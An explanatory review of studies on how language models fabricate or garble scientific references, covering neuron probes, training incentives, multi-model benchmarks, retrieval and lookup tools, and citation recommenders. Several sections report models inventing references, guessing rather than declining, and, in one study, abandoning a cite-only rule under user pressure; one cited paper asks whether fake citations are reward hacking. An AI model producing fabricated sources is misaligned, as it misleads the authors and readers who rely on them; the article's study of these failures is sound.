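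Chen and colleagues identified the individual units, or neurons, whose activity best predicted errors. They found between 30 and 224 for each field, out of about 1.77 million. Quadrupling the activity of the title neurons cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%, while silencing them raised it to 82.8%. Silencing the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%.

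The evidence that these neurons cause the errors is weaker than it appears from those numbers. Each condition involved only about 100 references, so a gain of six percentage points is about six references. Fully silencing the year and venue neurons made those two fields slightly less accurate. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct author lists to zero, and the team did not amplify a random set of neurons for comparison, so the damage may have been general. The probe results are firmer, and suggest that a program with access to a model's internals could warn that a particular field is probably wrong, though so far only for computer science references.

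### Why models guess instead of declining

A model could avoid fabrication by saying that it has no reliable reference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training discourages this at two stages. Three of the paper's four authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof treats the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. If E is the set of plausible but false statements and V the set of valid ones, then

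error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and is normally small after pretraining. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in its training text. For arbitrary facts like this, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong, because a large number of facts seen once implies many more that the text never mentions.

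References fit this theory less well than birthdays do. The *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most publications appear several times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Few should be one-off facts, yet models often get them wrong. The paper suggests that a neural network is a poor way to store such records compared with a database. That explanation seems right for well-known papers, but an obscure paper's full author list and page numbers may appear so rarely that the birthday argument applies to them too.

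The second stage is post-training, in which developers adjust the model to give useful answers and judge the results with standard tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 5% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

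"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

The *Nature* version includes an experiment on how the scoring rule changes which model looks best. The researchers had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and decline whenever their two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when errors carried a one-point penalty. It also lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the more reliable version.

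The questions in that experiment were not about references, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the idea on citations. The study compared models' answers to 900 questions on law, science and medicine before and after post-training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Explicitly asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three models without post-training. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the rise.

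We would expect this if training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. A model trained to follow instructions may simply supply citations when asked. Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven".

Chen and colleagues' results favour the simpler explanation. They tested one model before and after post-training, requiring both versions to write references. The two versions did about equally badly. When asked for 15 references, they got every field right in 2.3% and 3.1% of them. Post-training may therefore affect how readily a model gives a reference more than how well it recalls one. Both studies used small or mid-sized models, so this may not hold for the largest ones.

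### The test of 26 models

The broadest comparison of recent models is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, which Topaz's group released in September 2026. The researchers took 69 passages from published papers in ten biomedical fields, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply the missing reference in full, with a PubMed number or DOI. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and could not search the web.

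Repeated runs with two versions of the prompt produced 24,518 usable responses. The researchers searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, reviewed possible matches by hand, and sorted the responses into four classes.

| Outcome | What the model gave | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title of a real paper and an identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
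| Partial match | The title of a real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | A title that matched no paper in the search | 55.4% |
| Declined | No reference | 1.7% |

Even verifiable references contained metadata errors. The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Most of the faulty lists had the right first author followed by invented co-authors, which fits Niimi's finding about the order in which models learn the parts of a reference. A reference with this error would pass a title search, and its identifier would lead to the right paper.

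Every field was correct in 48.3% of the verifiable references, or 14.9% of all responses. Much depended on whether the model named the authors correctly. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave verifiable references in almost the same share of responses (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. As a result, Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the best result in the test, compared with 19.9% for Sonnet 4.5.

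The five models first released in 2026 did better than the full set, with 35.3% of responses fabricated and 31.8% correct in every field. Among these five, Mistral Small fabricated 71.4% of its responses, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fabricated 14.5%. Without Mistral Small, the average fabrication rate would be about 24%.

All these rates may be higher than an author would see in ordinary use, because the missing reference was itself fabricated in 50 of the 69 passages. Some of those sentences may have no suitable source. The researchers adjusted for differences between models in the mix of passages, but did not report a separate rate for the 19 passages whose original reference was real.

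In a test based on the 50 passages, the models almost never repeated fabricated references that were already in print. The titles they produced had an average similarity of 0.34 to those of the published fabrications, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. The models mostly invented new references, so removing the published fabrications from training text would probably not help much.

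### How declining changes the ranking

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the test, at 10.2% of all requests, but it also declined 52.1% of them. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. The table shows both rates for the five models with the lowest fabrication rates across all requests.

| Model | Declined | Fabricated, out of all responses | Fabricated, out of references given | Verifiable, out of all responses |
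|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.1% | 10.2% | 21.3% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3% | 18.5% | 18.6% | 77.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 32.7% | 38.4% | 34.3% |

Of the 26 models, Opus 4.8 ranks first on fabrication as a share of all responses, fourth on fabrication as a share of references given, and twelfth on verifiable references. Haiku 4.5 drops from fifth to ninth between the first two rankings. Opus 4.8's first place is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval (6.3% to 14.4%) includes Sonnet 4.5's rate.

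A fabrication rate can be calculated out of all responses or only out of the references given, and the right choice depends on what the author does when the model declines to give a reference. If the author then finds a source by hand, the rate out of all responses is the relevant one, because it predicts how many fabricated references the model adds to the manuscript. The rate out of references given is more relevant for an author who keeps asking until the list is full.

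The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose can be used to compare the two models. If a verifiable reference earns one point, a fabricated one loses L points, and anything else scores zero, then per 100 requests Opus 4.8 scores 34.8 − 10.2L and Sonnet 4.5 scores 76.6 − 13.0L. Opus 4.8 scores higher only when L is above about 15. A penalty that large might be reasonable for an author who never checks references, since one fabrication in print can be very damaging. If the author checks every reference, a fabricated one wastes only a little time, and Sonnet 4.5 is more useful, provided the author also corrects the listed co-authors.

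Declining a request helps most when the model would have got it wrong. It is unclear whether the requests Opus 4.8 declined were of this kind. Opus 4.6 answered nearly everything, and 18.6% of its references were fabricated, compared with 21.3% of the references Opus 4.8 gave. The two models may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

A model can also offer fewer references, which a percentage alone would not show. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, Claude provided 43 references and ChatGPT provided 152.

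### Why studies find different rates

*GhostCite* asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 references the researchers could extract, 50.29% matched no real title. The rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. These rates include requests made both with and without online search, so they don't measure recall from memory alone. Online search had no consistent effect.

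Three of the models also appear in the 26-model test. Two had similar rates in both studies: Gemini 2.5 Pro had 59.47% in *GhostCite* and 50.6% in the biomedical test, and Llama 4 Maverick had 45.84% and 48.1%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 14.23% in *GhostCite* but 43.9% in the biomedical test. Both studies counted a reference as real if its title was at least 90% similar to an existing one, so the definition can't explain much of that gap.

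How often a model invents references probably depends partly on the type of request. A model can answer an open-ended request for papers on computer vision with the most famous ones, which models reproduce well. Filling a gap in a passage requires a source on one narrow point, and the right paper may be obscure. *GhostCite*'s rates are therefore a poor guide for an author who wants support for a particular sentence.

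The rate also varies by subject. Across the 13 models in *GhostCite*, it averaged 28.80% in computation and language but 80.19% in digital libraries. DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in the catch-all category of other computer science. Prompts can also cause failures. Every reference that Grok 4 gave in artificial intelligence failed the check, mostly because the model had assembled them from parts of the example papers in the prompt.

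For every developer with several model sizes in the 26-model test, the smallest model gave the fewest verifiable references. The verifiable share for Alibaba's Qwen3 rose from 0.9% with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) to 12.9% with 235 billion. An average over many small models is therefore a poor guide to the chatbot a scientist is likely to use.

The definition of an error can make an even larger difference. Niimi's 100 references had an error rate of 17% if only nonexistent papers count as errors, and 85% if any wrong detail counts.

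The setting may matter as much as the model. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of the chatbot on questions from orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%) were fabricated, although fewer than half of all the references were entirely correct. In *GhostCite*, GPT-5 fabricated 50.92% of its references. The orthopaedic study asked about well-documented treatments in an ordinary chatbot session, whereas *GhostCite* sent bulk requests through a programming interface.

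Studies of the first ChatGPT models are now mainly of historical interest. In the best-known one, Walters and Wilder (2023) found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

Neither large test covers the models released since May 2026, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The closest evidence concerns web addresses. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a study of search technology, had six of these newer models write ten addresses from memory for each of 5,000 searches. Depending on the model, 38% to 61% of the addresses appeared in a collection of 349 million pages that people had clicked on. The rest were not necessarily fabricated, since some may be real pages that nobody in the data had visited. Still, the results suggest that the newest models have difficulty recalling exact identifiers without looking them up.

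## Does access to search stop the errors?

Search makes fabricated references much rarer, but references to real papers still often have wrong or missing details. Two 2026 studies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the 26-model biomedical test, it had no search and fabricated 14.5% of its references. Liu and colleagues gave it medical questions with web search on and found no fabricated references among about 3,800 citations. Search may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.5 had to name the source of one particular sentence in the biomedical test but could cite any relevant trials in the medical study.

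Claude Sonnet 5 did less well in the medical study. It gave 23 citations that matched no real publication, a little under 1% of its total. It also made metadata errors in 5.9% of its citations to real studies, compared with 1.5% for ChatGPT and 0.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*MagTrace* (2026), a November test, also found a gain from search. It asked for the magnetic order of materials (the pattern in which their atoms' magnetic moments line up), with papers as evidence, and scored citation integrity by whether the cited papers exist, are eligible and support the claim. The score was 0.425 without search, 0.812 with a single search and 0.867 with the full research agent, so one search brought most of the improvement.

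### From request to reference

When an author asks a search-based tool for the source of the Transformer's 28.4 BLEU score, the tool first has to turn the request into a search query. Errors can start at this step. The model may skip the search, as GPT-5 did for 12.2% of well-known papers when Rao and Callison-Burch gave it a search tool for every request. A vague request can also fit several papers. Szeider's example, "Chaki ieee25", matches more than one record in DBLP, the computer science bibliography.

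A bibliographic database returns a record with a separate field for each citation detail, while a general web search may return a blog post about Transformers or a preprint page with a different date. If the collection being searched doesn't contain the right paper, every result is wrong, however well the search works.

Next, the model selects a result and writes a sentence that cites it. It may select the vision transformer paper because the topic is similar. In research agents, several models may handle a citation before it reaches the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a system called MS-Agent, in which the searching agents cite internal notes by a code such as "02e74b". A coordinating agent should replace each code with the web address of the note's source. If it doesn't, the reader gets a meaningless code, even when the note supported the sentence.

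Finally, either software copies the stored record into the reference or the model writes the details out again. If the model writes them, it generates them piece by piece, as it does any other text. The retrieved record makes the right name or page number more likely, but patterns learned in training still affect the result. Rao and Callison-Burch report that models often find the right paper and then reconstruct its details from memory. The claim about memory is partly an inference, because the companies' search tools do not show whether the model copied a detail or recalled it.

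### A system built on a paper database

OpenScholar, an open model for answering research questions, searches only scientific papers. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published it in *Nature* in February 2026. They first tried giving a model Google search results. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026), that version sometimes cited less relevant papers, relied on a single paper or took material from a blog post.

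Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) explains that the team then assembled 45 million open-access papers and built an index of passages from their full texts. The software searches this index and ranks the results, and the model writes an answer that cites them. A self-assessment step then refines the answer.

In the team's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citation accuracy was similar to that of human experts. The press release *Computer science* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that OpenScholar's answers were 6.1% more correct than GPT-4o's and 5.5% more correct than those of PaperQA2, another literature tool. The benchmark contained 3,000 queries and 250 long answers written by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience.

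The comparison with GPT-4o exaggerates OpenScholar's advantage over current models. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the best models in the 26-model test fabricated between 10% and 19% of references from memory. OpenScholar also can't cite papers outside its collection, which is less than a quarter the size of Semantic Scholar's.

A tool can also score high for citation accuracy and still get details of its references wrong. The computer science part of OpenScholar's benchmark later became ScholarQA-CS2. As *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) explains, that benchmark scores a citation by whether the source supports the claim, so a wrong page number would not affect the score.

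### How often the details are right

Rao and Callison-Burch measured those details directly by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for references to 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each request gave the title and first author, so the model only had to find a named paper. It had to answer in BibTeX, a plain-text format that stores each detail of a reference in a labelled field.

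The models got 83.6% of about 23,000 fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Most of the errors were omissions, which made up 10.1% of all fields. The models got another 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8%, and took 1.0% from a different paper or the wrong version of the same paper.

Accuracy depended heavily on how well known and how old the paper was.

| Papers | Fields right | Page numbers right | Entries right in every field (range across models) |
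|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (most cited, 2010–2022) | 92.7% | 93.2% | 60.3–68.2% |
| Rarely cited (2015–2025) | 82.0% | 74.9% | 42.7–49.6% |
| Recent (2025–2026) | 65.0% | 41.4% | 23.0–39.3% |

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on memory even when they can search. That is probably part of the explanation, but popular papers are also easier to find because they appear on many more web pages. One of their own checks suggests that being easy to find matters. GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for artificial intelligence papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. All of these papers appeared after the model's training cutoff of October 2024, so memory can't explain the drop. Search engines had probably indexed fewer of the newest papers.

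The quality of the search also seems to matter more than the number of sources consulted. Gemini 3 Flash consulted a median of 8 sources per entry and GPT-5 consulted 50, but Gemini was more accurate overall (88.9% of fields against 81.4%). Gemini's accuracy was 9.7 percentage points lower on recent papers than on popular ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 38.7 points lower.

The 50.9% figure relies on a lenient check of author names, which required only the first author's surname to match. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, author accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. About a quarter of the entries that failed the stricter test differed only in name formatting, but a third left out co-authors.

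The medical study's much lower error rates are compatible with these results because the two studies counted errors differently. Liu and colleagues accepted any form of citation, even just a trial name or a working link, so they did not count missing page numbers as errors. Rao and Callison-Burch asked for complete entries and counted any missing field as an error. Their rates are the better guide for an author who wants a finished reference list, although all three companies have since released newer models.

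### Two patterns of error

If errors were spread evenly, an accuracy of 83.6% per field would leave only about 23% of entries entirely correct. The actual share is more than twice that, so the errors must be concentrated in some entries. Rao and Callison-Burch identify two patterns.

In wholesale substitution, the model gives the details of a different paper, so the author, title, venue and year tend to be wrong together. When the author was wrong, the title was also wrong 71% of the time. An isolated field error affects only one or two details of an otherwise correct entry. Title errors were often isolated, and the author was also wrong in only 33% of entries with a wrong title. Many of the wrong titles differed from the record only in minor formatting details.

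Isolated errors were far more common than wholesale substitution. Of the 1,372 entries with any error, 895 had only one or two wrong fields. Only 14 had three or more fields from the wrong source, which was the study's definition of wholesale substitution. The other 463 had at least three errors but did not meet that definition. Some of these had missing fields rather than another paper's details, including 23 cases where the model returned no usable entry and the study counted every field as missing.

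A writer can detect a wholesale substitution by checking the reference's author, venue and year, but has to compare every field with the record to find a wrong page number.

### Dead links and invented links

Chatbots with search often cite a web address instead of a full reference. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether such links work. They checked about 23,000 links in answers that ten AI systems had written to 100 research questions.

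A program requested the page behind each link. If the server returned an error or the connection failed, the program looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive that has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. A saved copy shows that the page once existed, so the link is out of date. If the archive had no copy, the team judged the link invented. They made an exception for one error code, 403, because publishers' websites often use it to block automated visitors.

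The share of links judged invented ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Links | Not working | Judged invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

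Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the simpler systems did on average. Multi-step research therefore doesn't always produce more invented links, although it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At their individual rates, an average report from Gemini's agent would contain about 15 invented links out of 113, and a report from OpenAI's agent would contain one or two out of 41.

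Rao and colleagues suggest that Gemini's agent may blend parts of real addresses while writing a long report, and that OpenAI's may be restricted to pages it has visited. They could not check either idea because the companies do not disclose how the agents work.

The archive had no copy of any failed link from four OpenAI models with simpler search, including the GPT-4o version in the table. A search index usually includes some pages that have since disappeared, so this suggests that the models wrote these addresses without retrieving them. The evidence is weak, however, because the four models had only about 110 failed links in total.

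The test can err in both directions, although Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. It counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it and the page is now unreachable. Temporary connection problems can have the same effect. When the team reopened a sample of unclear links in a full browser, about half of those that had failed to connect led to working sites. The test can also undercount, because it misses invented addresses that happen to open a page.

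If a model cites a real paper and only the link is invented, the reference has a metadata error but is not fabricated.

The team collected another 168,021 links from three newer models, and 8.2% of them did not work. Across fields, the rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and it reached 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in healthcare. These figures are weaker evidence that the models invented links, because the team took the links from the source lists that the search tools returned. A dead link could easily come from an outdated search index.

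*ScholarEval* (2025), which tested tools for evaluating research ideas, found that at least 1.07% of OpenAI Deep Research's references were invalid, compared with at least 19.07% for Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that up to 80% of Llama's citations in some answers were fabricated.

### Does retrieval rule out fabrication?

Retrieval only adds documents to the text the model works from. The model can still generate the name or address of a source that was not among them, unless other software prevents it. This contradicts the claim by Rao and colleagues that invented links cannot occur "by construction" when a system retrieves from a known collection. Their example is an early system from 2020 that searched a fixed index of Wikipedia.

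In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) gave two OpenAI models four real papers and asked for a literature review covering six topics, with at least one citation for each. None of the four papers covered the last two topics. When the prompt allowed any literature the model knew, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations (25.2%). In 27 of those 34, it attached the wrong authors or year to a real preprint number. The smaller GPT-4o-mini fabricated none, but it wrote about the two topics the papers didn't cover without citing anything.

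A second prompt told the models to cite only the supplied papers and to mark any topic those papers did not support. Under this rule the two models gave 168 different citations, none of them fabricated, and marked 88 of the 90 unsupported topics.

However, the rule was only an instruction, and a user could override it. When the user replied that the editor would not accept gaps, GPT-4o-mini added a fabricated or outside citation for 72% of the unsupported topics, and GPT-5.2 did so for 8%.

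To make fabricated references impossible, a system has to meet four conditions:

- Every record in its collection describes a real work.
- The model cites a work by choosing the key of a retrieved record, and software rejects any other key.
- Software prints the reference from the stored record.
- The model has no other way to cite a work, such as naming an author and year in its own sentence.

The first condition can fail even in large databases such as Google Scholar, which has entries for nonexistent works. The last condition is hard to enforce because a model can mention a paper anywhere in its prose. A tool that only produces a reference list can avoid this problem more easily than one that also writes the manuscript.

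*CiteLLM* (2026) describes a tool that takes its references from academic repositories. In a test that asked for five references per sentence, all of the tool's references were real, while ChatGPT with internet access often gave invalid ones.

A system that meets all four conditions can still choose the wrong paper, copy a mistake from the database or miss a better source outside its collection. The cited paper may also fail to support the sentence that cites it.

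### Looking up the record

The simplest way to fix a faulty reference is to fetch the official record and correct the reference from it. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote a small program called clibib to do this. Given an identifier such as a DOI or PubMed number, it returns one record from the Zotero Translation Server, which draws on Crossref, DBLP, PubMed and other databases. If that fails, it queries Crossref directly. The lookup does not use a language model. Given only a title, the program chooses the closest match, which is less reliable.

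They tested two versions. In the single-stage version, the model searches the web for the paper's DOI or address, calls clibib and writes the entry in one process. In the two-stage version, the model writes an entry as before, and a separate program fetches the record. The model then compares the two and replaces its own details with those in the record.

| Fields right | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
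|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 81.4% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Single-stage lookup | 86.7% | 84.0% | not tested |
| Two-stage lookup | 92.5% | 87.2% | 94.9% |

Across the three models, two-stage lookup raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for the single-stage version. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models do better when they don't have to search and revise at the same time.

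The comparison gives the two-stage version an advantage, however. The single-stage model has to find the paper's identifier itself, whereas the two-stage program, according to the published algorithm, starts from the benchmark's own web address, DOI or title for the paper. This would help most when the model had found the wrong paper. The GPT-5 results are consistent with this, as two-stage lookup corrected 57.1% of the details that came from the wrong source and single-stage lookup corrected only 15.1%.

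The 78.3% is therefore probably higher than an author would get from only a title and a first author. An author who already has the DOI can import the record straight into a reference manager without a language model.

The same Zotero server also supplied many of the "correct" answers for the benchmark, which could inflate the gains. Rao and Callison-Burch checked for this in the three research fields where they had also consulted DBLP or PubMed. The improvement there was larger than average (9.8 percentage points against 8.0), so they argue that inflation is unlikely. But DBLP and PubMed had matching records for only about half of the papers in those fields, so inflation remains possible.

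Lookup is also least reliable for some of the papers where it is most needed. In the single-stage test, 11.1% of lookups found no record. The figure was 14.7% for recent papers and 18.2% in artificial intelligence, where many workshop papers and preprints have no indexed DOI.

### Checking links in a loop

Rao and colleagues built a program called urlhealth that repeats their test on each link. It reports whether the link is live, dead but archived, probably invented or impossible to classify. They gave three models urlhealth and web search, then asked them 435 questions. The models could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again.

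The share of links that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These final rates include only links the program could confirm as broken. It could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or limited its requests. In the browser check of similar links, 11% were dead. If that rate also applies here, another 1% to 2% of all links were dead, and the true rates are closer to 2%.

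The loop works only if the model acts on the results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano called the program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged. Some questions took as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the final links still did not work.

The program in a loop of this kind tests only whether a page exists, so a model can pass by replacing a broken link with a working one to a less suitable page.

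### Copying the record without the model

In Szeider's system, the model doesn't retype bibliographic records. When it has identified a paper, it passes the paper's DBLP key to a separate program, which fetches the record immediately and writes all the records to a file at the end. The model still has to copy the key, but a mistyped key can lead only to an error message or to the record of a different real paper.

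To test the design, Szeider had Claude Sonnet 4.5 find 104 computer science papers from incomplete descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The model did this with web search alone, with DBLP search while writing the entries itself, and with DBLP search and automatic copying of the entries. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Result | Web search, model writes | DBLP search, model writes | DBLP search, software copies |
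|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely right | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The last two columns show the effect of retyping most clearly, because the model searched the same database in both. When it wrote the entries itself, it left out details such as the DOI or page numbers in more than a third of them, but it didn't introduce any wrong values in this test.

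The 82.7% is a best case for database coverage. Szeider chose all the papers from DBLP and used DBLP's records as the correct answers, so the database contained every paper and a copied record was correct by definition. Neither would be true for an author who cites papers from many fields.

Copying did not reduce the share of wrong papers, which stayed between 15% and 19% with all three methods. Szeider attributes these errors to the vague descriptions and expects that many would disappear if the model could ask the author which paper was meant. *MuninAI* (2026), a research system that groups can run on their own computers, includes a safeguard of this kind. When a description matches several documents, the software returns the list of candidates instead of letting the model take the first one automatically. It also accepts a title in place of a DOI, so the model does not have to invent one.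 If the model supplies a DOI that appears in neither the user's request nor an earlier search result, that DOI may be fabricated.

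## Do citation tools find the right papers?

In Szeider's test, the author already knew which paper to cite and needed only its record. A citation recommender has to find a paper the author may never have seen. When a sentence clearly points to one paper, one of the better programs finds it about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as a person given two minutes to search. Programs score much lower when they have to suggest a whole reference list or decide where citations belong.

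Some recommenders suggest an entire reference list from a manuscript's title and abstract. Others suggest papers for a single sentence, sometimes also using the text around it, which researchers call local citation recommendation. A paper can belong in the reference list and still be wrong for a particular sentence, so a tool that does well on whole manuscripts may not help an author who needs support for one claim.

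### How a recommender searches

Comparing a sentence carefully with millions of papers would take too long, so most recommenders work in two stages. *Public Profile Matters* (2026) describes a fast retrieval stage that narrows the collection to a small set of candidates and a slower re-ranking stage that puts them in order.

Retrieval usually relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program computes a list for every paper in the collection in advance. When an author enters a sentence, the program computes a list for that sentence and returns the papers whose lists are closest to it.

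*Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (Basseri, Protopapas and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from astrophysics to show why searching for similar text isn't enough. Two papers say in nearly the same words that ageing stars with few heavy elements do not produce a superwind (a strong outflow of gas). Both should cite a 1991 paper by Bowen, which estimates that such stars have too little dust to drive the gas outward. Bowen's passage is about dust and never uses the word "superwind". A similarity search given one of the two sentences is therefore likely to rank the other above Bowen's passage, although only Bowen's paper has the evidence.

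The team tested ways around this on 14,735 sentences from review articles, with the citations removed. The collection held 52,618 papers, which they split into 460,801 passages. Searching with the sentence alone put an average of 71.2% of its cited papers among the top 25 suggestions. Adding the three preceding sentences to the query reduced this to 67.1%, and adding the abstract reduced it to 53.5%, probably because the extra text pulled the search towards the general topic. The best approach found 76.4% by running two searches, one with the sentence alone and one that included the two sentences before it, and taking results from each in turn. Re-ranking with BM25, a standard keyword score, added only half a percentage point.

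More recent programs let a language model run the search. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called CiteAgent, which can take up to 15 actions to search Semantic Scholar, read papers from the results, and select one as its answer. If a promising paper cites an earlier one as the source of the finding, the agent can search for that earlier paper, which a similarity search cannot do.

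### Scoring a ranked list

Two measures are common. Recall at k is the share of the right papers that appear among the first k suggestions:

recall at k = (right papers in the top k) / (all right papers)

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also accounts for the position of the first right paper in the list. Each query scores 1 divided by that position, or zero if the list contains no right paper, and the MRR is the average score over all queries.

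Suppose a tool suggests ten papers for each of three sentences, and each sentence has one right paper. The tool ranks the right paper first for one sentence and third for another, and misses it for the last. Recall at 1 is 1/3, and recall at 3 and recall at 10 are both 2/3. The MRR is (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 4/9, or about 0.44. If the tool moved the third-placed paper up to second, recall at 3 would stay the same but the MRR would rise to 0.5.

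Recall at 10 matters most for an author who reads all ten suggestions. Only the first suggestion matters when a tool inserts citations automatically.

Scores also depend on the size of the collection searched. SPECTER2, an embedding model designed for scientific papers, scored 42.8% on recall at 25 in the astrophysics test. It scored zero in CiteME, where it had to rank the right paper first among all the papers in Semantic Scholar.

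### One sentence, one paper

Press and colleagues created CiteME because they thought the existing tests were poor. They examined 50 excerpts from each of four widely used datasets and judged only 21% of the excerpts reasonable. Many of the others were so broad that several papers would have fitted, or cited a paper without making a claim it could support. Some simply named the author or the method.

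For CiteME, four graduate students collected excerpts from machine learning papers. Each excerpt had to point to exactly one source. For example, a sentence about a database of 10,297 papers from one conference is very unlikely to fit more than one source. The final set has 130 excerpts.

Twenty experts who had not helped to build the test tried 100 of these excerpts, with up to two minutes for each. They found the right paper 69.7% of the time and took 38 seconds on average. When a second person tried the same excerpts, at least one of the two succeeded on 93% of them, so nearly all the excerpts are solvable.

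Language models without search scored between 4.2% and 18.5%. CiteAgent, running on GPT-4o, scored 35.3%. Press and colleagues examined 50 of its failures. In half of them the agent had misread the excerpt, for instance by searching for an author named in a neighbouring citation. In another 32% it settled for a paper that roughly matched. In the remaining 18% it found a paper that discussed the right source and selected that paper instead, so an author who accepted the suggestion would be citing second-hand.

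Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CiteGuard*, gave the agent new actions that let it search the full text of papers for a phrase, look for a keyword within one paper, and ask for the text around the excerpt. With GPT-4o, these changes raised the average score from 35.4% to 45.1%, although in a direct comparison of the two agents the plausible gain ranged from 0.3 to 16.3 points. Changing the language model to DeepSeek-R1 made a larger difference, bringing the score to 68.1%, close to the human result.

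That comparison makes the program look somewhat better than it is, because the experts had only two minutes. On the 23 hardest excerpts, DeepSeek-R1 found only 15.2% of the papers and people found only 21.7%. But the program costs about half a cent per citation, and an author can run it on every sentence.

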